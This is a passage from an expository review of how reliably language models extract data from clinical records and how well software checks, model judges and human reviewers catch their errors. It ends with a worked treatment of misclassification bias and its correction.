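Defenders of automation can reply that a repeated error is easier to find and fix than hundreds of unrelated ones. Once developers find it, they can change the prompt and rerun every record overnight, whereas a hospital that discovers a careless abstractor has to pay someone to redo the charts.

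In a study by Goodman and colleagues, 6 of the model's 21 false positives at the first group of hospitals were people in independent retirement housing, and 3 were patients for whom a doctor had only recommended a future move. The researchers clarified these points in the prompt and tested it at Johns Hopkins, whose notes they hadn't used to write it. Accuracy, measured against the original human answers, rose from 93% to 96%. However, the new prompt missed one more of the patients identified by the reviewers than the original prompt had, so correcting one kind of error can introduce another.

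*Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* found similar gains after one round of revision. Accuracy rose from 85% to 92% for T-stage and from 84% to 92% for tumour type. These figures come from the 150 reports used during development, so the improvement may be smaller on new reports. However, the prompt change Li and colleagues tried made little difference.

How easily people find a fault also depends on how often it occurs. A reviewer would notice the wrong reasons for catheterisation within a few patients. If a fault is caused by an unusual phrase that appears in one report in 200, a reviewer would have to check about 600 random reports to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In an archive of two million reports, the same fault would produce 10,000 errors. A new model version or report template can also introduce faults that earlier checks could not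 have found.

The models in these studies also did not flag their own errors. Matheson and colleagues found the problem with catheterisation because two abstractors had already answered the same questions, and Goodman and colleagues found errors in their study by comparing the model's answers with those of people who had read the notes.

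## Whether software can do the checking

The second claim in the case for dropping human checks is that software can find the errors in extracted data, so no person would have to reread the records. Some researchers already act on this claim. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) used software to compare each value extracted from cancer records with the text the model had given as evidence. It also applied separate rules to detect common mix-ups, such as recording bone destroyed by cancer as a fracture. The aim was to make the data more reliable "without requiring manual curation". Several such checks are available, but each misses some kinds of error.

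### Range and consistency rules

A range rule rejects values that can't be right. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 recorded an impossible albumin level, perhaps because it had confused albumin, a blood protein, with haemoglobin. An upper limit on the albumin field would have caught the error.

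The lung clinic could require nodule sizes between 2 and 30 mm. That rule would flag 1.4 but accept 9, the nodule's old size. A consistency rule compares values with each other, for example by requiring the previous CT to be earlier than the current one. The swapped date 2024-02-09 passes that test too. To catch it, the software would have to look up the patient's earlier scans and find that none took place on that date.

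*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a wider set of rules for comparing an AI-written summary with the patient's record. They cover numbers, negation, the order of events, and findings that exclude or imply each other. For example, pneumonia implies antibiotics, so the software flags a summary that mentions pneumonia but omits the antibiotic in the record. Such rules can find some omissions, but only where a developer has anticipated the connection. Nothing else in the CT report implies an old rib fracture, so no such rule would detect its omission.

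Li and colleagues found that models' date and number errors often break a format rule, and suggest dividing the work by field. Fields with reliable answers and detectable errors would pass automatically unless they broke a rule, and a person would check the fields that depend on interpretation. But in their endometriosis schema, 176 of the 185 fields were categorical or text. Unless most of those could be exempted from review, a person would still have to check about 95% of the fields.

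### Quotations from the source

If the model has to quote the words behind each value, software can search the report for the quotation. A model that enters "former" for smoking status when the report doesn't mention smoking has nothing to quote. It can leave the quotation blank, invent one or copy an irrelevant passage. A simple text search exposes the first two, so the check is a good defence against fabrication.

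Checking that the model's quotation appears in the source text is a weaker defence against mis-recording than against invented findings, because a mis-recorded value usually comes from a real passage. A model that records a nodule's current size as 9 mm can still accurately quote "14 mm, previously 9 mm". The check doesn't help with omissions, because a model that misses a rib fracture and enters "not stated" provides no quotation.

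Checking that a quotation supports the value is harder than checking that it exists. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured both, using guidelines on heart disease and diabetes rather than patient records. They asked 14 models to answer 222 questions about the guidelines and to support every claim with a quotation. Software checked the wording, and another model judged whether the quotation fully supported the claim. The table shows four of the models.

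| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 scored low mostly because its quotations were too short to support everything it had written. Nearly all of its claims had partial support, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%, so the low score doesn't mean that most of the claims were wrong. An extracted value is much simpler than a sentence of medical advice, so the gap between quotation and claim should be smaller in extraction. It can still occur, because the words "14 mm" alone don't show that the measurement is current or that it refers to the nodule.

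### Repeated answers

A model that is guessing may guess differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to estimate how uncertain a model is. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (they used ten), with its settings adjusted so that the answers can vary.
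2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "14 mm" and "1.4 cm" form one group. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The measure of spread is the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum is over all groups. The simplest version estimates p(c) as the share of answers in group c, and it performed about as well as a version that uses the model's internal probabilities. The next table shows the simplest version applied to invented answers about the CT report.

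| Field | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule location | Right upper lobe (10) | 0 |
| Nodule size | 14 mm (8), 9 mm (2) | 0.50 |
| Smoking status | Former (4), never (3), not stated (3) | 1.09 |
| Rib fracture | Not stated (10) | 0 |

A clinic could send every field with an entropy above 0.3 to a person, who would see the nodule size and the smoking status. The omitted fracture would not be flagged, because the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects arbitrary errors and doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

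Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, where 50% would be chance. But the researchers had removed the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few errors to study when they had those passages. An extraction model has the source text, so the 79% may not apply to it. The method also requires more model runs. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025), which used it for questions about medical images, needed 15 times as many.

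### Confidence thresholds

In selective automation, a system calculates a confidence score for each answer, accepts the answers above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) tested this on the labelling of chest X-ray reports. They trained four small models, one each for body parts, findings that are definitely present, findings that are definitely absent, and uncertain findings such as "possible edema". They chose the thresholds using 256 sentences and tested them on another 255.

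The output's score is the number of correct labels divided by the total of correct, extra and missed labels. The table shows three settings, from the loosest threshold to a strict one.

| Accepted without review | Score of accepted text | Score of text sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 228 of 255 (89%) | 0.867 | 0.706 |
| 160 of 255 (63%) | 0.897 | 0.769 |
| 140 of 255 (55%) | 0.919 | 0.772 |

The thresholds separated easy text from hard text. But at the strict setting, about 8% of the labels in the accepted text were still extra or missing, and an even stricter setting was no better.

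Many of the remaining errors were probably omissions. A finding that the model never recorded has no confidence score, so it can't fall below a threshold. When Shetty and colleagues raised the threshold for findings that were definitely present, precision rose from 92.7% to 97.8%, but recall was only 76.4%. Uncertain findings didn't reach even the lowest target score of 0.80 at any threshold, and the researchers recommend that a person review every report that seems to contain one.

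They estimate that the strict setting would cut labelling time by 55%. However, the 255 items they call reports appear to be single sentences, because the whole test set was 511 sentences from 100 reports. A person would have to open a report if any of its five or so sentences failed, so the saving on whole reports could be much smaller. The thresholds would probably also need resetting at each new hospital.

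The source of the confidence score matters too. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which cancer patients a physician should review when a model sorts their drugs into first, second and later courses of treatment. Patients were chosen at random, by the model's own stated confidence, or by how consistently physicians had decided similar cases. In a simulation, choosing by physicians' consistency reached an error rate of 5% with 28% less review than choosing by the model's stated confidence, and 46% less than choosing at random. These figures imply that choosing by stated confidence needed about 25% less review than choosing at random.

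### A second model as checker

Unlike a range rule, a second model acting as a judge could notice that 9 mm is the nodule's previous size.

Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from Ye and colleagues, who audited MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models calculate medical risk scores from patient descriptions. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the patient data on which the answer key was based. Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, check each of the 1,047 test answers five times, and they counted an answer as a likely error if Gemini marked it wrong in at least four runs. They found 279 likely errors (26.6%). A physician reviewed seven of them and agreed with the model each time.

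The same model then calculated the scores again without seeing the original answers, and the results implied that at least 27.3% of the original answers were wrong or were given where no valid answer existed. Three physicians worked out 50 of the most disputed scores themselves. Their scores matched the model's new answers in 37 cases and the original answers in 10.

The audit found errors that would have taken physicians a very long time to find alone, but it is weaker evidence that physicians were unnecessary. Even on answers for which most runs had agreed, the model differed from the physicians in 13 of the 50 cases, although these cases were chosen for being contentious. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that five runs of one model can also make the same mistake. Because the physicians concentrated on disputed answers, the study can't show how many errors the audit missed.

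Model checkers are particularly poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* made a single change to each of a set of accurate medical consultation notes and tested whether a model would score the altered note below the original. Across eight designs, the model did so in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%. Even when the model listed the consultation's facts first, it detected only 25% to 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of the intact ones. Extraction may be easier to check because the schema already lists what to look for, so a checker can be asked whether the report mentions a rib fracture rather than whether anything is missing.

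Software can also overlook a missing "no". *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) includes seven real reports that doctors had later corrected. Four named the wrong side of the body, two had typing errors and one had left out a negation. Two models each found four of the seven errors, and neither found the missing negation. The models were given only the faulty reports, and seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

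Two tests from outside patient records show more clearly what model checkers let through. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from the guidelines and accepted or rejected it. GPT-5.4 then gave a second opinion on 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. A physician who didn't know either model's verdict reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the others:

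| Claims accepted by the first checker | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second model | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |
| Random sample of the rest | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |

Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign of error, although the numbers are small. A reviewer who read only the disputed claims would read 4% of the 300. But if 2.2% of the other 289 were wrong, the reviewer would miss six or seven errors and find only about a third of the total.

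The checker also rejected many correct claims. Of its 606 rejections, 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. A single run found 36% to 41% of the errors that the researchers confirmed, and three runs combined found 71% to 80%. When the system automatically rewrote rejected claims, it introduced new errors, which made up 17 of the 49 confirmed errors that it still flagged in the final answers. Letting the checker overwrite values in an extraction pipeline could damage correct data in the same way, so it is safer to have it only flag suspected errors.

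The other test comes from a scoping review, a broad survey of published research, on health and urban planning. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents and a table of data that a person had extracted from them. They had added deliberate errors to the table, including two swapped columns and swapped rows. The model found 2 of 39 errors. The swaps had put wrong content in 40 cells, which the model reported as correct, citing page numbers in support. The model dates from 2024 and had to check five documents at a time, so a current model checking one report would probably do much better. Still, the test shows that a model can cite page numbers in support of wrong data, so its citations are not proof that the data are correct.

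Using a different model as the checker may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. This mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models.

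### The cost of false alarms

Every false alarm takes up a person's time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, tried to reduce false alarms in a system that proofreads radiology reports. The system looks for contradictions, such as a finding in the right side of the brain that the conclusion places in the left. In the first pass, a cheap model removes headers and other material that might interfere with the next step. In the second, a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, lists possible errors. In the third, o3 re-examines each one and drops those that a radiologist wouldn't consider errors.

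Kim and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary reports with no planted errors. A single-pass version flagged 191 reports, of which 12 had a real error, a precision of 0.063. The three-pass version flagged 88, of which 14 had one, a precision of 0.159. On two external sets of 300 chest X-ray reports, the three-pass version had a precision of 0.133 (2 of 15 flags) and 0.105 (2 of 19), so reviewers had to dismiss between six and nine false alarms for each real error. The precision figures may be slightly too low, because the team counted typing errors and errors they couldn't confirm without the images as false alarms.

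At $3 per review, the three-pass system cost about $270 per 1,000 reports, of which less than $6 was for running the models and the rest was for human review. Reviewing all 1,000 reports at the same rate would cost $3,000. The system therefore saves a lot of work even with its false alarms, but nobody read the unflagged reports, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

Precision was low mainly because published radiology reports contain few errors. Extraction errors are usually more common than that. The next table is based on a hypothetical checker that flags 90% of the records with an error and, like the three-pass system, about 7.5% of those without one.

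| Records with an error, out of 1,000 | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 68 | 57% |
| 50 | 45 | 71 | 39% |
| 10 | 9 | 74 | 11% |

As extraction models improve, a larger share of the checking software's flags will be false unless that software improves too. Reviewers would then spend most of their time confirming correct values.

A checker that flags more errors than people do isn't necessarily more accurate. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes and unaided clinicians flagged errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, the software may have raised false alarms, or both may be true.

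### What would show that checks are enough

The evidence supports using these checks to decide which values people should review first. A value is more likely to be wrong if it breaks a rule, lacks a supporting quotation or differs between two models. Reviewing only those values takes much less time than reviewing all of them.

To show that human review is unnecessary, a study would have to measure the errors in the values that pass every check. The researchers would first fix the prompt, the model, the checks and the acceptable error rate for each field. They would then draw a random sample of the passed values, including those marked "not stated", and experts would extract the same fields from the source without seeing the model's answers.

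Two studies have used parts of this design. Schwethelm and colleagues froze their pipeline before three doctors audited its output, and they didn't correct the extractions under review, so the measured accuracy describes the data as released. But the doctors saw the extracted values next to the source text, which can make a plausible error easier to accept. Masimov and colleagues hid the verdicts from their physician and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That interval is too wide to show whether the method would meet the needs of a clinic that requires an error rate below 1%.

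To show an error rate below 1%, the lung clinic would have to check about 300 values per field, or about 1,800 for all six fields, and find no errors. Rare findings would require many more. The clinic would also have to repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the report layout.

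## What human reviewers catch and miss

The third claim is that human review adds little because reviewers approve nearly all of the model's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is well known from other medical software. In a human-in-the-loop workflow, a person confirms or corrects each value before anyone uses it. If automation bias is strong, the reviewer has to be paid but most of the errors remain. Review could also do harm if people trust the data more because a clinician has approved them.

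The case for human review depends on how reviewed model output differs from unreviewed output. Most studies instead compare reviewed output with the work of people who had no model.

### The inflammatory bowel disease study

Neuse and colleagues tested human review on an existing research database at Mount Sinai in New York. Junior physicians had filled it in by reading the charts of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, a group of chronic gut disorders that raise the risk of bowel cancer. The researchers used 150 patients to develop their prompts and picked 38 others at random for the test, after excluding patients with unusually long or short records. The median test patient still had 279 notes.

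One clinician experienced with such records filled in every field for the 38 patients, and these answers became the reference standard. The researchers then compared two open models that could run on the hospital's own computers, and chose MedGemma 3, a medical model from Google with 27 billion parameters, over Llama 3.3 70B.

Two residents, a fellow and a medical student took 20 patients each. Each reviewed the charts of ten patients in the usual way and, for the other ten, corrected the model's values in an interface that showed the notes each value came from.

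| | By hand | Correcting the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Values that matched the reference | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Median time for the date of diagnosis | 65 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Median time for earlier dysplasia (precancerous changes) | 28 seconds | 8 seconds |

Accuracy rose most on fields that required several notes. On prominent facts such as smoking history, the two methods were about equally accurate and did not differ significantly in time. Neuse and colleagues suggest that a person searching hundreds of notes in a hurry may stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention.

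The gain of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 32) comes from four people at one hospital. The reference standard is also uncertain. When two raters independently agreed on a value, the reference clinician had the same value 81% of the time according to the methods section, but every time according to the limitations section. If 81% is right, the study marked about one in five of these agreed answers as wrong, so neither 68% nor 89% is a reliable measure of accuracy, although the comparison between them may still hold.

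The study doesn't show how much the reviewers improved accuracy, because it has no score for uncorrected output on the same 207 values. MedGemma's average accuracy of 69.3% can't be compared with the 89% measured after clinicians' corrections, because the two figures cover different selections of fields. The 69.3% is an average over twelve fields, three of which count as zero because the model never extracted a value. The other nine average about 92%, so the clinicians could have corrected many errors or hardly any.

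The model recorded a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%). Those 1,063 cases are all possible combinations of field and value, including those where the reference had a value, so the rate among blank fields must be higher. Neuse and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 the reviewers removed.

This is good evidence that correcting a model's output can beat unaided chart review when time is short. Evidence on how many of a model's errors reviewers catch has to come from studies of drafted documents, where researchers have compared the text before and after review.

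### How much clinicians check

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. Of these, 56 used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, they said they checked 70.3% of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record. If errors are spread evenly across outputs, almost 30% of them would get through even if staff caught every error in the outputs they checked. The true share checked is probably lower, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

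Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the association was modest (a rank correlation of −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1). Trust may make people careless, or people who rarely check may trust the tools more because they find fewer errors. Checking was incomplete even though nearly three-quarters of the users worried about factual errors and 64% had found at least one that could have affected a patient's care.

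In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients the physicians had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the source notes. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions.

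The reviewers' accuracy hardly changed, at 86.7% with access to the summary and 88.1% without. They were selective about when they relied on the summary alone, doing so for 83% of questions about past heart procedures but only 28% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. The summaries were good enough that relying on them did no measurable harm, but the study can't show whether the reviewers would have noticed a wrong one, because the researchers didn't plant any errors.

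Small features of the task also affect how many errors people report. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in. When they had to supply the right value for each error they reported, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors, though they also changed fewer values that were already right. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate. The task wasn't medical, but reviewers of extracted clinical findings face the same temptation to leave errors uncorrected, because accepting a value takes one click and correcting it means searching the notes. A clinic could let reviewers mark a value as doubtful and leave the search to someone else.

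Seeing a model's answer can also change a reviewer's judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts for subjective qualities, and those who saw a model's suggestions gave labels closer to the model's. They felt more confident but weren't faster. The effect may be weaker for clinical facts, because there is usually a right answer.

Reviewers are sometimes right to change their judgment after seeing the model's. A physician who took part in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* graded the importance of 24 facts from consultations in under eight minutes, without seeing the model's grades, and disagreed with the model on 15. After seeing its grades and reasons, the physician raised five of the 15 to "critical", matching the model. The paper attributes these changes to context the physician had missed on the quick first pass. Automation bias might also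 explain some of them, and the test could not separate the two.

### Which errors survive review

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a randomised trial in a children's emergency department. An open model drafted discharge documents for 58 children, and doctors edited 48 of the drafts before signing. They were much better at removing invented content than at correcting misread abbreviations.

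| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) |

Most of the additions are fabrications in the strict sense, while the abbreviation errors are mis-recordings. On a chest report, "PE" can stand for pulmonary embolism or pleural effusion. If the model picks the wrong one, the result is still a real diagnosis that is plausible on a chest report, so a reviewer has to check the original abbreviation to notice the error. A doctor who was there can more easily spot an invented procedure, because they know it didn't happen.

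The doctors corrected 24 of these 44 errors. The trial's raters judged none of the discrepancies left in the final records to be serious, but a rare serious error could easily not have occurred in so few documents.

The result for fabrications agrees with a small audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Of 50 AI drafts, one described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Six physicians each edited that draft. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced physician left it in.

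Other results are less encouraging. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited two summaries of each hospital stay, one by a model and one by a physician. Attending physicians then rated the edited versions and found slightly more invented or distorted content in those the model had drafted, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of these errors were minor, such as events in the wrong order. The residents had made over 20% fewer edits to the model's drafts, perhaps because those drafts read better.

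Review has also worked well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study of notes made by speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in the sentence, which a reader notices at once. Language models rarely make this kind of error, so their errors are probably harder to spot.

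The third claim is therefore partly right. Reviewers do miss errors, and in the emergency department trial they missed most of the errors that looked plausible. But they removed from the documents more than half of the 44 errors counted.

These figures may be too optimistic for extraction. The emergency doctors in the trial were discharging their own patients and could check the draft against memory, whereas an abstractor has usually never met the patient and can check the value only against the notes. Extraction errors are also more often plausible, such as a real measurement from the wrong scan.

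### Why omissions are harder to see

Most review interfaces show the reviewer what the model extracted and highlight the text it cited. The reviewer can easily reject an invented value when the highlighted text is unrelated to it, and can catch a wrong nodule size by comparing it with the highlighted text. But if the model misses a rib fracture, the reviewer sees "not stated" and no highlighted text, and can check that answer only by reading the report.

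The CT report takes less than a minute to read. A clinic that extracts data from single reports can therefore display the whole report next to the fields and ask reviewers to read it before they look at the values.

It is practically impossible for reviewers to read whole patient records. The test patients in the inflammatory bowel disease study had a median of 279 notes, and the median note had 1,479 characters. That comes to roughly 410,000 characters, or about 70,000 words, which would take four to five hours to read. The clinicians spent a median of 3.6 minutes per patient with the model and 9.4 minutes without it, so they could not have read the full record either way. Neuse and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could not see values the model missed, and they want future versions to let reviewers add them directly.

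Reviewers face the same difficulty when they see only part of a document. In another exercise from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a physician was asked to decide whether ten suspected omissions from notes were real. Eight items showed only the relevant part of the note. The physician declined to answer two of those eight, commenting on one that he or she needed to see more of the note.

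It is less certain that people generally find omissions harder to catch than other errors. The same paper says this weakness may be specific to models, because the published comparison it draws on found that physicians missed omissions about as often as factual errors. *For the record* takes the more common view that omissions are harder because the reviewer must notice what is absent. Both could be right if the difficulty depends on how much of the source the reviewer has read.

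Some omissions also matter less than others. The emergency department audit found six omissions in its 50 drafts. When physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of 36 notes left out the same item, which suggests that many physicians didn't consider it important. Such omissions can matter more in a database, because a researcher may need the detail that a busy doctor would leave out.

Reviewers can look for omissions without reading everything. For each important field marked "not stated", the interface could show the document most likely to contain the answer, such as the latest pathology report for tumour stage, or run a word search. A search for "fracture" would find the old rib fracture in the CT report. Each check takes extra time, so this is practical only for the few fields where a missing value would do real damage.

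### What researchers need from a review tool

Sivaraman and colleagues built a tool called Libretto with the seven cancer research teams in their study. A researcher describes what to extract, a model (usually GPT-5 mini) extracts it from the patients' notes, and the researcher checks the results one patient at a time. Clicking a value opens the note it came from with the relevant words highlighted. The researcher can approve, reject or comment on the value.

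The teams had asked for the highlighting from the earliest mock-ups, and it was one of the features they valued most. The physicians in Verma and colleagues' study also liked having references, but these were at the bottom of the summary. Some asked to see the source by hovering over the text so they wouldn't have to scroll down each time. People will presumably check sources less often if it takes several steps.

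A link to the source doesn't help much if there are too many values to check. One researcher's first prompt for tumour information produced more than 300 extractions for a single patient, most of them duplicates. In other cases the model extracted conflicting values, and researchers had to choose between them based on the type of note, its date, or whether it came from their own hospital. Some suggested that the tool should rank the values by the reliability of their sources. An interface that shows only the value the software chose would hide the conflict from the reviewer.

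The researchers also wanted to choose their own test cases. One asked to see a patient whose cancer had progressed from stage 2 to stage 4, expecting the model to make mistakes in such cases. Libretto couldn't find such patients because the change of stage was recorded only in the notes. A tool that could search for difficult cases would make better use of a clinician's time than one that presents patients in order.

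The hardest question was when to stop checking. One researcher verified five patients at a time, adjusted the prompt until the results looked right, and would then run it on 100. Five correct records in a row are weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that gets 45% of records wrong would produce them about 5% of the time. Each change to the prompt also makes the earlier checks less relevant. Sivaraman and colleagues saw no hallucinations in any of the projects, but they didn't formally measure accuracy, and they write that publishable results would need a more rigorous evaluation.

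The researchers expected people to stay involved, and one said "a human would always have to double check" when two sources conflict. This is an opinion from people used to doing the work by hand, but it is consistent with how often they had to use their own judgement to decide which note to trust.

### Which values to review

A clinic can have people check every field, only the riskiest fields, only the values that software flags, or a random sample of values. Suppose the lung clinic has extracted six fields from 1,000 CT reports, and 120 of the 6,000 values (2%) are wrong. A reviewer takes 15 seconds per value and corrects 60% of the errors they look at, slightly more than the doctors in the emergency department trial did. The two riskiest fields contain half of the errors. The software flags half of the errors and 5% of the correct values. For the random sample, a person extracts 300 values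 without seeing the model's answers, takes 40 seconds on each, and finds all the model's errors in the sample.

| What people check | Values | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors left | What it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every field | 6,000 | 25 | 72 | 48 | Plausible values that reviewers accept |
| The two riskiest fields | 2,000 | 8.3 | 36 | 84 | Errors in the other four fields |
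| Flagged values | 354 | 1.5 | 36 | 84 | Errors the software can't detect, including many omissions |
| Random sample | 300 | 3.3 | About 6 | About 114 | Nearly all errors outside the sample |

Under these assumptions, checking every field removes the most errors but is by far the slowest option. Checking only flagged values corrects about 24 errors per hour, compared with 3 for checking everything. This advantage depends on how well the software flags errors.

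Full review doesn't always save time over writing by hand. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a randomised trial in Kyoto, 17 ophthalmologists wrote documents for simulated patients from scratch or by editing a model's drafts. Editing saved about a minute per discharge summary, but the difference was not statistically significant. The savings at Mount Sinai were larger, probably because most of the work there was searching, which the model had already done.

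In the cardiac registry study, Matheson and colleagues analysed 157 questions individually, and the models were less than 80% accurate on 18 of them. The published average and spread imply that those 18 questions accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the errors. A hospital could therefore see about half of the errors by checking only the riskiest questions, about a ninth of the total, though it would first need human answers to identify them. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of selective review for endometriosis reports, with software checking for mechanical errors.

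In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed a model's output on the written plans of clinical trials. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 items flagged because it was least confident, and on all 24 items sampled at random from the rest. This suggests that low confidence was a useful sign of error. But with only 24 items, the error rate among the rest could still have been as high as 12%, about the same as among the flagged items. The experts may also have been more likely to agree because they were confirming a decision the model had already made.

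For that reason, a clinic shouldn't estimate its error rate from the number of corrections its reviewers make. In the example, reviewers who check every field correct 72 of 6,000 values, so the clinic would estimate an error rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 2%. The distortion can be much larger. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the model's F1 score on some labels was up to 0.56 higher when measured against annotations by people who had seen its suggestions than against annotations by people who hadn't.

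The best use of limited time is probably to review the flagged values and the riskiest fields, and have someone extract a random sample of the remaining values without seeing the model's answers. Checking the sample corrects few errors, but it lets the clinic estimate how many the other checks miss. If a field's error rate is too high, the clinic can add it to the fields that people always check.

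A clinic can also plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. It might alter 50 correct values before review and count how many the reviewers fix. If they fix 30, they catch about 60% of such errors, and 72 corrections of the model's own errors would imply that it made about 120. The planted errors need to resemble the model's own, such as old measurements entered as current ones and real findings changed to "not stated". If they are all as obvious as a nodule of 1.4 mm, the clinic will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. The clinic also has to restore the 20 altered values that the reviewers missed before anyone uses the data.

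## What extraction errors do to research, reporting and care

The fourth claim is that some errors will remain in the data but won't change the results. Whether this is true depends on what people use the data for. An error that is dangerous for one patient can have almost no effect on an average over 10,000.

### How errors weaken a comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether patients on drug A get pneumonia more often than patients on drug B. The true rates are 20% on drug A and 10% on drug B, a risk ratio of 2.0. A model reads the notes of 1,000 patients on each drug and detects pneumonia with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

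| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, recorded by the model (90%) | 180 | 90 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, wrongly recorded as having it (5%) | 40 | 45 |
| Total recorded | 220 (22%) | 135 (13.5%) |

The risk ratio in the extracted data is 22 ÷ 13.5, or 1.63. Drug A therefore seems to raise the risk by 63% when it really doubles it, an error epidemiologists call misclassification bias.

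The false positives cause all of this distortion. With perfect specificity, the model would record pneumonia in 18% and 9% of patients, and the ratio would still be 2.0. False positives add a similar number of patients to both groups, which brings the two rates closer together. The distortion is much greater for rare events. If the true rates were 2% and 1%, the same model would record 6.7% and 5.85%, a ratio of only 1.15, and the researchers might conclude that the drugs were equally safe.

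A larger study would not help, because repeated errors like these don't average out.

### Correcting the result

Researchers can undo this bias if they know how often the model makes each kind of mistake. The recorded rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the false positives among everyone else. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (recorded rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

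The corrected rate is (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 20% for drug A and (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 10% for drug B. The same formula corrects an error rate measured by a model judge.

Researchers have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from records that people have checked by hand, and small errors in these estimates matter. The corrected risk ratio would be 1.81 if they thought the specificity was 97%, but 2.31 if they thought it was 93%. To know a specificity of about 95% to within 2 percentage points, they would need to check the records of roughly 460 patients without pneumonia. Figures from another hospital are a poor substitute, since the same model can perform very differently on different records.

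Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't require a separate estimate of sensitivity and specificity. Experts extract the field from a random sample of records, and the researchers use the sample to measure how far the model's average is from the experts':

estimate = model's average over all records + average of (expert's answer − model's answer) in the sample

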